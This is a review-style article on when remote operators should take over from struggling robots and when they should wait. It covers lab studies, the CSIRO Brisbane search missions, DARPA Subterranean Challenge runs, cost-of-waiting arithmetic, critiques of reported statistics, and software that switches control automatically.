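If the robot has only missed a grasp, the person may not need to drive it. White, Bisland and colleagues (2020), in *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface*, had 25 people direct a robot as it stacked three cups into a pyramid. When the camera indicated that a cup had not been lifted, a window offered three choices: "try again", "continue" and "cancel". People needed "continue" because up to 30% of the alarms could be false.

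Without added errors, this interface was faster than driving the robot with a gamepad, and people rated it better on every part of the workload questionnaire. The researchers then gave each pickup a 15%, 30% or 45% chance of going wrong. Completion times rose, but frustration was the only workload rating that changed significantly, with a difference between the 15% and 45% conditions. Only one person switched to preferring the gamepad at 45%. Everyone had already used the interface without errors, so practice may have hidden some of the extra effort.

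Retrying took few extra attempts partly because the errors were random. If every attempt has the same 45% chance of failure, a cup needs 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 attempts on average, compared with about 1.2 when the chance is 15%. But a gripper that misses because its camera is misaligned will probably miss again on a retry.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, supervisory control without errors was on average 72 seconds faster than manual control. With three errors, taking over the whole task would therefore save time only if each correction added more than 24 seconds. This is only an estimate, because the second experiment had no manual condition, but it suggests that making a few quick corrections takes less time than doing all six actions by hand.

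Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, found a less favorable result for step-by-step help. Two robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of trash, following a plan from a language model. When the arm failed to find, grasp or place an object, the robot could retry or ask a remote operator to do that step by teleoperation. The team collected more trash with this help than without it. With help, it did nearly as well on easy items as people who controlled the robots throughout, but it fell further behind on hard ones, such as empty bottles that tipped over and crumpled paper that the camera failed to recognize.

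A likely reason is that the robots spent time on failed attempts before the operator took over, while people who controlled the robot throughout avoided those attempts. If so, it makes sense for the operator to handle an item from the start when the robot nearly always fails with it.

Correcting one step also creates a handover problem that full teleoperation avoids, because the robot has to continue from whatever state the person left. Hasegawa and colleagues had the operator describe the correction in words so that the language model could update its plan. The Carnegie Mellon robots could recognize when an operator had finished the assigned job, but they lost coordination if the operator did extra jobs or undid earlier work. Simmons and colleagues planned to let operators make smaller corrections, such as telling the robot to use a different connector, instead of always taking complete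 control.

None of these experiments gave people the same robot errors and randomly assigned some to fix one step and others to finish the whole task by hand. That comparison would be fairly easy to run with a robot arm and would answer the question much more directly.

### When the operator cannot do better than the robot

A person who takes over a robot remotely is still limited by its hardware. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, studied a nursing robot that collects medicines from shelves. In one of the five failures they simulated, an object was too large for the gripper. A remote operator using the same gripper can't pick it up either, but someone in the room can do it by hand. Genua and colleagues used an earlier user study to estimate that a remote operator needs 40 to 90 seconds to resolve a failure and a person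 on site needs 10 to 50.

Their software sends each failure to the person best suited to it, while trying to balance the workload. In a computer simulation, this raised the share of failures resolved in time to 95%, from 78% with random assignment. But random assignment is a weak comparison, and the simulated on-site helper could never run out of time because the limit was always at least 50 seconds.

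Remote operators can also cause new errors. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), after a bolt driver failed, one operator took over and tightened the bolts by remote control, with 95% success. In the only failed attempt, the arm collided with itself without the operator noticing. The interface showed the arm's full posture, but the operator also had to attend to the bolt.

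The controls make a difference too. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) tested a new takeover method for robots with dexterous hands. It reports that operators took an average of 42.8 seconds to pick up and place parts, 19.1% less than with ordinary teleoperation, and had 87.5% fewer failed grasps. Operators were already in control when the clock started, so the times don't include the handover. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) also found that interface design mattered when operators used a robot arm to recover from faults in automated laboratories. Its test of operator guidance is hard to interpret because the guided trials always came after the unguided ones.

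Some errors happen too quickly for human takeover to help. *RoboPSer* (2026) describes a robot hand that spins a pen between its fingers. Two operators each tried to rescue it from two selected failures in each of three tricks, with up to 240 attempts per failure. They never succeeded, whether they took over the whole hand or only part of it. Corrections worked when the operators guided the search and scored the results while software optimized the finger movements. The hand could then repeat those movements without live human control.

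## Do the gains appear in real search missions?

Having an operator seems to help in real search missions, but probably more by redirecting robots that are working than by taking over from ones that have failed. In six half-hour missions with an operator, teams of robots found 90 of 96 objects. In six matching missions without one, they found 81. The operators used the joystick for only about two minutes per mission. Most of the time, they let the robots drive themselves and told them which areas to search first.

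Search missions also involve problems that the maze and the tabletop tasks left out. One person looks after several robots, so helping one means neglecting the others, and a robot in trouble may be out of radio range.

### The Brisbane missions

The figures above come from a study by Robinson and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2024. They report 16 missions, about ten hours in all, but only 12 compare teams with and without an operator. The other four were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, all with an operator. The operator drove the robots for 8.65 minutes of those four hours (3.6%), mainly to reach new areas, and this led to two extra finds. Because the operator had done so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed one.

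The researchers ran the 12 comparison missions over three days at a Brisbane test site owned by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Most missions used two tracked robots and one Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and two added a second Spot. Each course had 16 objects to find, such as ropes, helmets, drills and a mannequin representing a survivor, and the layout changed every day. Each of the two operators first ran a mission with full control of the robots, then watched the robots search the same course by themselves.

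A find scored a point if the operator submitted the right type of object and a position within 5 metres of the true one. The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so a person had to check the reports even in the autonomous missions. In those missions, the operator could only confirm reports that were already correct, while an operator in control could also fix a wrong label or position.

Operators in control had four main options:

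- full autonomy, in which the robots divided the search among themselves;
- directed autonomy, in which the robots still did so, but the operator could assign a task or raise or lower the priority of an area;
- waypoints;
- teleoperation.

They used directed autonomy for 70% of mission time and full autonomy for 12%. Teleoperation averaged 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission and never exceeded 3 minutes 5 seconds. Robinson and colleagues give its share of mission time as 7.6% in one place and 1.25% in another. Two minutes of a thirty-minute mission is about 7%, so the first figure is closer to the measured time, but both shares are small.

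### What the operators added

| Six missions in each condition | With operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found (of 96) | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered (square metres) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Distance travelled (metres) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a report | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking at a report to scoring it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
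| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

Teams with an operator found 11% more objects, covered 11% more ground and travelled 14% further than the robots alone. The published percentages are slightly lower because they are calculated relative to the average of the two conditions. The conditions differed by only one safety event, which is too little to support the published claim of a 34% reduction.

Robinson and colleagues report significance tests only for the workload questionnaire, on which operators rated the missions they controlled as more demanding. The number of finds is fairly weak evidence by itself. Two of the six pairs of missions tied, so the nine-object difference came entirely from the other four. Even if the operator's team won all four, a sign test, which uses only the winner of each pair, would give a p of 0.125. In one autonomous mission, two objects were also classified after the half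 hour was up. However, teams with an operator averaged 15 finds out of a possible 16, which left little room for a larger benefit to show.

The benefit also varied a lot between courses. In one pair, both teams found 15 objects, but the team with an operator did so eleven and a half minutes sooner. In another, both found all 16, and the robots alone were four minutes faster.

Operators who were directing the robots took longer to deal with the robots' reports. The two average delays add up to about 3 minutes 24 seconds from detection to score, compared with 1 minute 39 seconds when operators only handled reports. Part of this gap may come from the fixed order of the missions, since operators had already seen many of the objects by the autonomous run. The researchers also hadn't asked anyone to respond as fast as possible. But directing three robots very likely slowed operators down at least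 a little.

Robinson and colleagues predicted that teams with an operator would recover from errors faster, but they published no recovery times, the measure most relevant to takeover. Their conclusion that operators speed up recovery therefore depends on interviews and individual incidents, such as the narrow passage where the robots got stuck without an operator.

### Rescuing, redirecting and correcting reports

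An operator could raise the score by freeing a stuck robot, sending a working robot somewhere better, or correcting a report. Only freeing a stuck robot can be a takeover in response to a robot's error. The experiment allowed all three actions in one condition and none in the other, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Correcting reports earned at least one point. In the first mission, an operator used the map to work out where an object really was, and doubted that the team could have scored it otherwise. Redirecting the robots probably mattered more, since operators spent most of their time in directed autonomy, which they said they used to save time and to favor areas likely to contain objects.

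That skill may not carry over to a real disaster. Both operators were experts with at least two years on the system and about 100 missions each, and they knew similar test sites well enough to guess where objects might be. The researchers had also placed radio relays around the course in advance. An operator searching an unfamiliar building with poor reception would probably help less. Novices might do better to intervene even less. In *I call shotgun!*, they did best when they focused on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

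The narrow passage is the clearest case for human rescue, but even there driving the robot by joystick may not have been necessary. The operator who watched the autonomous run said that one robot got through the gap and then stopped because its software generated no new task on the other side. He thought driving it a little further would have restarted the search, but that a couple of waypoints would probably have worked too.

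A third set of missions, in which the operator could set priorities but had no joystick or waypoints, could separate these effects. An easier way would be to check the mission logs and record whether the robot was stuck at the time of each intervention.

### When stepping in helped and when it didn't

The interviews give a better idea of which interventions were useful, although they are the operators' own judgments. The operators thought intervention had helped, or would have helped, when:

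- a robot had already failed several times to get through a tight doorway;
- a robot was moving slowly because of nearby obstacles, and a brief push on the joystick would clear them;
- time was running out and part of the course was still unexplored;
- a robot was heading for ground where it was likely to fall.

The last of these came from an autonomous mission in which a Spot robot walked into a grassy area and fell. The operator said he would have moved it away, which might have prevented the fall. That intervention would have come before the error and depended on knowing that grass was a problem for it.

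Other interventions made little difference. One operator said of the hints he had given the robots, "I don't think they were necessarily necessary". Another expected the robots' routes to leave too little time, but they covered the area anyway, and he concluded that his interventions on that course had saved only a little time. Operators also had reasons to intervene that had little to do with the robot. One admitted that trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood and made him want to step in more often.

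The clearest case of harm came from an earlier cave run, outside the 12 missions, when operators who didn't trust the software took over manually. One recalled, "We caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware." A person driving by camera can't feel the slope under the robot, so the software may well drive better on rough ground.

After watching the autonomous missions, both operators said they trusted the robots more, and one planned to leave them alone unless there was a clear reason to intervene. Jiang and colleagues later used the same robot software in their simulator study of when people intervene.

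### The 2021 Subterranean Challenge final

The final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, held in a Kentucky cavern, offers many more examples of operators stepping in. These are observations rather than experiments, since every team had different robots and none repeated its scored run without an operator. Each team had an hour to find 40 objects, and only one person could control its robots.

Team MARBLE, which came third with 18 points, listed all its takeovers in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023). Its supervisor used teleoperation five times, not counting robot launches.

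| Start (min:s) | Length (seconds) | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | 240 | Enter a narrow cave corridor | 2 points |
| 21:54 | 598 | Cross a foggy stretch of tunnel | 6 points |
| 35:04 | 24 | Keep a robot from leaving the course | No points |
| 39:24 | 200 | Walk a robot down stairs | Failed |
| 49:40 | 21 | Keep a robot from leaving the course | No points |

(The published table swaps the points for the corridor and the fog, but the text repeatedly gives six for the fog.)

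The supervisor's drive through the fog is probably the best field example of a useful takeover. The robot's software couldn't plan a path through the fog, so the supervisor drove the robot by camera for ten minutes and then returned it to autonomy. It then explored several new areas and reported six objects. The net gain was probably less than six points, since the robot could have spent those ten minutes searching elsewhere. The effect of the corridor takeover is harder to estimate because nobody knows whether the robot would have gone in by itself.

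The other three takeovers achieved little. The two near the exit were precautions, since the software already treated the area outside as explored. The attempt on the stairs failed because radio contact kept dropping out, and it kept the supervisor busy for more than three minutes. Twenty-two seconds after it began, another of the team's robots slipped on a rock and fell. There is no evidence that the supervisor could have prevented the fall, but they were less likely to see it coming while driving a different robot. The five takeovers took up 18 of the 60 minutes. MARBLE had sent in only four robots so that its supervisor would have time to deal with problems.

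The winning team's run included something closer to a controlled comparison. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that two of the team's four-legged robots got stuck trying to retrace their steps after moving obstacles closed the passages behind them. Only the supervisor could cancel this behavior. One robot was in radio range, so he stopped it and sent it to explore elsewhere. The other was out of range and stayed stuck until the end of the run, and the supervisor didn't realize it was still working.

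Because the robots and their failures were similar, this is good evidence that outside help made the difference. But that help was a new command, not a joystick takeover. The robots also needed a person partly because of how the team had designed the recovery behavior. A rule that cancelled the retracing after a minute without progress might have freed both. A third robot from the same team got caught on a scaffolding pole for about 20 seconds and then drifted free, so an operator who rushed to help would have gained almost nothing.

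The final also shows why slow responses to reports matter. CERBERUS and CSIRO's team both scored 23 points, and CERBERUS won because its last scoring report came earlier, by about a minute or less. It nearly lost that advantage when its supervisor scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. During that time, he was directing robots while working through a backlog that included 30 gas reports from a single robot. The team had set the gas alarm to go off at half the official threshold.

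Better software can reduce this delay. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes how Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, redesigned its screens for checking reports. The team aimed to cut the time to check each report from about 90 seconds to 15. The operator still spent much of the final on reports.

Some failures were beyond any operator's control. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that CoSTAR's robots found 11 of 20 objects in a half-hour preliminary run, the only run in which they deployed normally. In the final, faults in the robots' own walking systems disrupted the launch, and the team scored 13 of 40 points. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) reports that Team Explorer, which came fourth, let its operator switch between exploration, waypoints and manual driving. Several of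 the leading teams kept manual control available, but their rankings don't show how much it helped.

### From the 2015 Robotics Challenge to 2026

The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge set robots eight tasks in a mock disaster, including opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link. Only three of the 23 teams completed every task. Crowe (2015), in *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge*, reported that the runner-up, Team IHMC, used a sliding scale of autonomy that let an operator take control when the robot seemed stuck. The team's later account, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), instead describes the robot as working under "scrupulous direct teleoperation". If that is right, the robot had little autonomy for an operator to override, and its success is weak evidence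 that human takeover helps when a robot errs.

Operator mistakes also caused failures for many teams in 2015, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), an account by the fourth-placed team. In NimbRo's second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion. The robot also got tangled in debris, a situation its crew had never practised. They took a long time to free it, and its motors overheated in the meantime, which made recovery harder. A human takeover can therefore be slow and cause further problems, even when the robot clearly needs help, if the operators have trained only for the task going well.

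Robots now need much less of this help. IHMC's 2014–15 robot took up to an hour to do its eight tasks. By 2026, the team's newer humanoid could go through doors and sort objects in tens of seconds, with little attention from an operator, though the tasks are different, so the times aren't directly comparable. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* reports a 2026 trial with a Spot robot, but it compared ways of alerting an operator rather than missions with and without one. Robinson and colleagues' 12 missions therefore remain the most direct field comparison, but they tested 2022 robots. If today's robots get stuck less often, they will need rescuing less, but operators may still know better where to search.

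## When should an operator step in, and when should they wait?

An operator should usually wait if the robot has a good chance of freeing itself soon, and step in early if waiting could wreck the robot or trap it permanently. The break-even chance of self-recovery depends mostly on how long a takeover takes, and with plausible figures it can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. In the most direct experiment on this question, novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, and their help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. But only five participants were experienced, and some of the published statistics can't be right.

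### The tunnel experiment

Jiang and colleagues recruited 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO and Monash University to supervise a simulated tracked robot. The aim was to explore as much of an unknown tunnel system as possible within a time limit. Each person saw four maps, and each map led the robot into a planned failure:

1. The robot meets obstacles at an intersection and gets stuck in a narrow tunnel.
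2. It makes a U-turn and gets stuck at a dead end.
3. Near the end of the mission, it goes back into an explored tunnel instead of a new one.
4. It struggles on a slope, tries again and gets stuck near an obstacle.

Participants watched the robot's map, planned route and camera feeds in identical recorded runs, and could place one waypoint per map. The researchers recorded when participants placed each waypoint relative to the planned failure, then simulated how much ground the robot covered with and without the waypoint.

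The researchers sorted participants into three groups after the study, using questionnaire answers. Novices had little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. Intermediates knew some AI or robotics but were new to this simulator and mission. The experienced group had substantial experience with the simulator or with AI and robotics.

| Group | People | When they stepped in | Area covered | Mean confidence (1–10) |
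|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11 | Earliest | Not significantly different from the robot alone (p = 0.13) | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Later, closer to the planned failure | More than the robot alone | 4.17 |
| Experienced | 5 | Later, closer to the planned failure | The most of any group | 6.8 |

Jiang and colleagues plot the intervention times without listing the averages, but their analysis implies that novices stepped in roughly 70 seconds earlier, on average, than the other groups. Times within a group varied with a standard deviation of about 110 seconds on the same map, so a randomly chosen novice would step in before a randomly chosen member of the other groups only about two times in three.

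Novices mostly reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, getting close to a wall or returning to areas it had already covered. After the first map, one novice thought they should have intervened sooner, and on the second map they stepped in "as soon as I saw continued difficulty". The more experienced people were more familiar with how the robot behaved and gave it longer to recover without help.

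On the third map, the robot did better alone than with people's help. It had no serious trouble until it took a wrong turn near the end, so anyone who stepped in before that was redirecting a robot that was working. Only a few people noticed the wrong turn and corrected it. The main danger of early intervention is that the operator spends effort on a harmless pause and may still miss the real mistake.

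### Did waiting make the difference?

The experienced operators waited longer, but they also placed better waypoints. Each waypoint has a direction as well as a position, and they used the direction to turn the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed the waypoint the wrong way, which caused detours, and on the first map they sent the robot into the narrow tunnel. Better timing, better waypoints or both could therefore explain the extra ground covered.

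The intermediates waited about as long as the experienced group but aimed more like the novices. Their robots still covered more ground than the novices', which suggests that waiting helped. The evidence is weak, though, because their lead over the robot working alone levelled off as the mission went on.

The limit of one waypoint per map also put anyone who stepped in early at a disadvantage. Someone who used the waypoint when the robot briefly hesitated had none left for the planned failure. In a real mission, they could have helped again. The experiment therefore probably makes early intervention look worse than it is, at least for an operator with only one robot.

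Researchers could fairly easily use the simulator to separate poor timing from poor placement, by applying each participant's waypoint at several different moments and running the mission forward each time. If novices' waypoints worked much better 30 seconds later, the problem was impatience. If they worked badly at every moment tested, novices need practice at placing waypoints more than advice about waiting.

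### Problems with the statistics

Jiang and colleagues tested the group differences with an analysis of variance, which calculates F, the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. A larger F is stronger evidence of a real difference, but how large it needs to be depends on the number of independent observations.

Their timing analysis has 96 residual degrees of freedom (108 runs, from 27 people on four maps, minus 12 combinations of group and map). It therefore appears to treat the 108 runs as if 108 different people had done them. But each person's experience was the same in all four runs, so the comparison between groups should have 24 residual degrees of freedom (27 people minus three groups).

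After this correction, the timing difference remains significant only if each person's four times correlated by less than about 0.2. If they were unrelated, p would rise from 0.006 to about 0.012. A correlation above 0.2 is quite likely, because some people are more patient than others. The evidence that experience affects waypoint position is weaker still, since its p-value rises from 0.037 to 0.05 even if each person's four choices were unrelated.

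The figures for waypoint position are also inconsistent. In the test of whether the effect of experience depended on the map, the sums of squares imply an F of about 4, which would be significant, but the table gives 0.12.

The comparison with the robot alone has a different weakness, because it seems to include only one robot run per map. Its degrees of freedom fit 112 runs, the 108 human ones plus four by the robot. A single run can't show how much the robot's coverage would vary on the same map, and in Chiou's pilot study the same narrow passage stopped the robot on some runs but not on others. The finding that autonomy beat people on the third map therefore depends on one robot run. The test of whether the group differences varied between maps was also not significant (p = 0.54).

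The p-values that Jiang and colleagues report for area covered can't all be right. Their overall comparison of the four groups gives F = 2.97 and p = 0.036, but they report p below 0.001 when they compare the experienced and intermediate groups with the novices and the robot. With an overall F that small, no comparison between two groups could give a p-value below about 0.02 on the test they used. The ranking of the groups may well be correct, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

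The novices' p-value of 0.13 also doesn't show that their help was useless. With four robot runs to compare against, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

### Confidence is a poor guide

Only 19 of the 27 participants rated their confidence: seven novices, seven intermediates and all five experienced participants. The novices and the experienced participants were about equally confident, and the intermediates were much less confident. The reported F for this difference is 23.29, but the published means and standard deviations give an F of about 9. The difference is significant with either value.

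Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices overestimate their ability while intermediates know their limits. This pattern is familiar, but people in the experiment had little chance to judge themselves accurately because the simulation ended when they placed the waypoint, before they could see whether it had worked. A fairer test would show people their results on a few maps and then ask them to judge themselves again. Until then, a team leader shouldn't use operators' confidence to decide when to trust their interventions.

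### A worked example of waiting

Suppose that a robot has just got stuck and a takeover would free it in 25 seconds. If the robot frees itself, it does so after 10 seconds on average. If it is still stuck after 20 seconds, the operator takes over. (All these figures are invented.)

If p is the chance that the robot frees itself within the 20 seconds, the average cost of waiting is

10p + 45(1 − p) seconds.

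The 45 seconds is the 20 seconds of waiting plus the 25-second takeover. An immediate takeover always lasts 25 seconds, so waiting is faster on average when p, the chance that the robot recovers on its own, is more than 4/7, or about 57%. If p is 80%, waiting takes 17 seconds on average, 8 fewer than taking over immediately. If p is 30%, it takes 34.5 seconds on average, 9.5 more.

A fixed limit of 20 seconds is a little crude. Waiting one more second loses one second, but it avoids a whole takeover if the robot frees itself in that time. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of recovery in the next second is above 1 in 25, or 4%. This chance tends to fall over time, because a robot that has been struggling for half a minute is probably more badly stuck than one that has only just stopped. The best policy is therefore to wait until the chance drops below 4% and then step in.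 If the chance never fell, it would make sense either to take over immediately or to keep waiting.

People do something like this by feel, as the participant who waited 10 to 20 seconds did, but measured figures would be better. Jiang and colleagues' simulator could provide them by running each map many times with no operator. These runs would show how often the robot frees itself and how long it takes, and would also make the comparison with the robot alone more reliable.

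*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a rule for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The rule is based on how common failures are, how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions.

It is easy to neglect how often a robot's pauses are real failures. Suppose a robot pauses 100 times and only 10 of the pauses are real failures. An operator who recognizes 90% of the failures, but mistakes 20% of the harmless pauses for failures, will step in 27 times, 18 of them unnecessarily. Someone who has mostly seen robots fail, perhaps in training, could easily step in too often with a robot that rarely fails.

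### How skill changes the decision

A faster operator loses less time by stepping in, so the robot needs a better chance of freeing itself to make waiting worthwhile. If a takeover lasts T seconds and the other figures stay the same, waiting is worthwhile when that chance, p, is above 20/(T + 10).

| Average time for a takeover to work (seconds) | Chance of self-recovery needed to justify waiting |
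|---|---|
| 10 | Waiting never pays |
| 15 | 80% |
| 25 | 57% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 20% |

The operator's time in the table should include failed attempts. A novice who takes 25 seconds per attempt and succeeds half the time needs 50 seconds on average, and should wait whenever the robot has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Genua and colleagues estimate that a remote operator needs 40 to 90 seconds to resolve a failure, which would put the threshold between 20% and 40%.

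On this reasoning, novices should be more patient than experts, but in the tunnel experiment they were less so. The most likely explanation is that they underestimated the robot. People who had worked with similar robots knew that many stalls clear up by themselves, while novices had little reason to expect this. Telling novices how often this robot frees itself might help them more than practice with the controls. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* examines how training affects performance when people can switch modes, a broader question than whether they know when to wait.

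Experience may be most valuable for telling one kind of stall from another. Suppose that in the worked example half of all stalls clear up 90% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. An operator who can't tell them apart averages 25 seconds per stall by always taking over, slightly better than the 25.75 seconds from always waiting. An operator who can tell them apart waits for the first kind and takes over for the second, averaging 19.25 seconds. This is almost six seconds less than always taking over, with no faster driving. Most participants in the tunnel experiment said they would rather the robot asked for help, and such requests might make this judgement easier.

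Even people who know the controls well don't always improve on the robot's actions. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They sensibly tended to step in when its progress had slowed, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by how much each action helped with the rest of the task.

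In the same study, every participant was less efficient when correcting the robot than when demonstrating a task, with efficiency measured against the shortest way of doing it. In the worked example, a team that estimates T from how quickly its operators normally do the job will therefore probably set it too low. It should time them on actual takeovers, starting from the awkward positions in which robots get stuck.

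The available controls matter as much as the operator. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of when to act on alarms about a failing robot, treats recoverability as depending on both the robot's situation and the intervention. Its method estimates the expected cost of each possible intervention from the same saved moment, including resetting the robot and trying again if the attempt fails. A robot wedged against a rock might be recoverable with a joystick but not with waypoints alone, or with ten minutes left but not with one.

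When the aim is to train the robot, operators may be advised to wait far longer than would be sensible in a rescue mission. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) advises operators to let a robot that has gone badly off course explore until the attempt times out, rather than correct it. It recommends that they step in and demonstrate the whole task only after five failed attempts in a row.

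### When waiting could do damage

Waiting loses at most 20 seconds in the worked example, but the result can be much worse in the field. A robot that slips further down a slope or overheats its motors while stuck may be unable to continue the mission, and one that drives out of radio range may be impossible to help.

Any extra risk of this kind counts against waiting. If the robot in the example has an 80% chance of freeing itself, waiting saves 8 seconds on average. But if waiting also adds a 2% chance of losing the robot for the remaining ten minutes, the expected loss is 0.02 × 600 = 12 seconds, and the operator should step in. At an 80% chance of recovery, waiting is better only if the added risk is below about 1.3%.

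The same arithmetic can justify acting before anything has gone wrong. If guiding a robot around a patch of grass takes 15 seconds and a fall would cause a ten-minute delay, the detour saves time on average when the chance of a fall is above 15/600, or 2.5%. So the operator in Brisbane who said he would have moved the Spot away from the grass was probably right, even if most robots would have crossed it safely. Precautions against a short stall are harder to justify. If the stall would last only 25 seconds, the same detour saves time on average only when the chance of a stall is above 60%.

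These calculations assume that stepping in is safe, but it can also damage the robot, as it did when operators rolled theirs in the cave. When both stepping in and waiting risk damage, the decision depends on which risk is larger, and on rough ground the robot may drive better than the operator.

### Why operators switch when nothing has failed

Many takeovers aren't a response to an error. In *Human-initiative variable autonomy*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) analysed how people in the maze experiment switched between the joystick and autonomy. From the data and watching the runs, Chiou concluded that operators switch for three reasons.

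People tend to return to a preferred mode whatever is happening. Most participants spent more than 60% of their time in autonomy, but one smaller group split their time about equally between modes and another mostly used the joystick. How much people trust the software and how much they like to be in control probably explain some of this variation.

Context also prompted some people to switch. They changed to autonomy just before they expected the card task, or took the joystick when they thought the robot was about to get into an awkward spot. Switching before a problem occurs can prevent an error, but it can also interrupt a robot that would have been fine.

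The third reason is falling performance, when the robot has already slowed down or stopped. Of the three, only this one fits the idea of an operator taking over when the robot errs.

The list is plausible, but Chiou did not publish how many switches had each cause. Some would also be hard to classify. A person who takes the joystick when noise first appears in the laser readings could be anticipating trouble or responding to it.

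How often people switch modes seems to be largely a matter of habit. Sixteen of the participants came back about seven months later for a version of the maze in which the software could also change modes. Chiou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the number of switches in each person's original and later runs, even though the later count included the software's few switches. If people are as consistent about when they step in, the tunnel experiment's assumption that all its runs were independent is hard to defend.

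More frequent switching was not clearly linked to better performance. In the original maze, the number of switches had an uncertain link with driving time and almost no correlation with speed on the card task (r = 0.016). The later experiment found no correlation with the driving score, but with 16 people it was too small to detect a correlation weaker than about 0.5.

People who spent more of the run in autonomous mode rated the work as easier (r = −0.45). Letting the robot drive may have reduced their workload, or people who found the task easy may have been more willing to let it drive.

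Experts also take over from robots that are working properly. One of the Brisbane operators told Robinson and colleagues that autonomous planning takes time and limits the robot's speed, and that he could bypass both and "go max velocity". That can be a good reason to drive the robot briefly if no other robot needs attention. But the same operator described teleoperation as a last resort, for "when the robot can't do something that you need it to do".

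Operators also take over when the robot has not erred, so a log of takeovers is not a reliable record of robot errors. Researchers who want to measure takeovers prompted by errors need to know why the operator acted. The easiest way to find out is to ask soon afterwards, as Jiang and colleagues did after each map. Researchers should also check what the robot was doing at the time, because an operator who took over out of habit may sincerely but wrongly remember that the robot was about to get stuck.

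## Can the robot detect failing performance and switch control itself?

Software can detect at least one kind of trouble, a robot that has stopped making progress towards a known goal, and switch control in response. Whether this helps a trained operator who can already switch modes is much less clear. In a simulated maze, people finished 44 seconds sooner with such software than without it, but they had also had more practice by then. When researchers gave two groups equal practice, the software made no measurable difference to driving time. In a real building, operators and software sometimes kept reversing each other's switches.

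### Measuring how well the robot is driving

The most detailed work comes from the Birmingham group that ran the 2016 maze experiment. In 2021, Chiou and colleagues published a switcher that they call "expert-guided". The expert is a second copy of the robot's navigation software, which plans a route on a clean map, with no sensor noise and no unexpected obstacles. It continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The switcher then works out the error:

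e_t = s_E − s_R

where s_E is the expert's ideal speed and s_R is the robot's actual speed. A robot may slow down for a moment for harmless reasons, so the switcher smooths the error with a moving average:

E_t = 0.06 e_t + 0.94 E_(t−1)

Each update moves the average 6% of the way towards the latest error. In the original version, when the average passed 0.07 metres per second, the software switched control from the operator's joystick to the robot, or the reverse.

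Suppose the robot has been driving perfectly, so the average is zero, and then stops dead. The largest possible error is 0.1 metres per second, because the robot can't speed up by more than that at once, however fast the expert would like it to go. With a constant error of 0.1, the average after n updates is

E_n = 0.1 × (1 − 0.94^n)

This gives 0.046 after 10 updates, 0.069 after 19 and 0.071 after 20, so the software switches at the twentieth update. That would be two seconds at ten updates a second, or 20 seconds at one. If the robot started moving properly again after 10 updates, the average would fall and the software would not switch.

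The error is capped because the expert's speed can exceed the robot's current speed by at most 0.1 metres per second. A robot driving at 0.1 metres per second where it could do 0.4 therefore seems to get the same error as one that has stopped, so careful driving could trigger a switch if it lasts long enough.

The switcher mainly detects robots that are slow or stationary, so it also misses some serious mistakes. A robot that drives quickly down the wrong tunnel has no error if the tunnel leads to the goal it was given. And because the expert relies on the robot's own estimate of its position, a robot that is lost but moving smoothly may appear to be performing well.

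### From a threshold to fuzzy rules

Chiou and colleagues chose the values 0.06 and 0.07 to match when human operators switched control. They replayed the robot motion recorded in the 2016 human-initiative runs through the switcher, tried many pairs of values, and compared the switches it would have made with those the operators made. They scored each pair by its total timing error, plus a penalty for every software switch more than five seconds from any human one, and kept the pair with the lowest score.

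This method is practical, but the software learns when people switch rather than when switching helps. Chiou's own analysis had found that operators often switch out of habit or because they expect trouble. A better training target would be the moments when a switch saved time, which the simulator could have estimated by continuing the same run with and without the switch.

The threshold version did badly in a small pilot. Chiou and colleagues report in their preprint that it was oversensitive to drops in performance and switched so often that it was intrusive and impractical. They replaced the single threshold with fuzzy logic, a method in which a value can belong partly to more than one category. An average error of 0.07, for example, counts as 67% "medium" and 25% "large". The new version had three rules:

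- if the error is small or medium, leave the mode alone;
- if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch;
- if the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave the mode alone.

The last rule covers a driver backing out of a corner. The robot is moving away from its goal, so the error is large, but taking control from the driver mid-manoeuvre could cause a collision.

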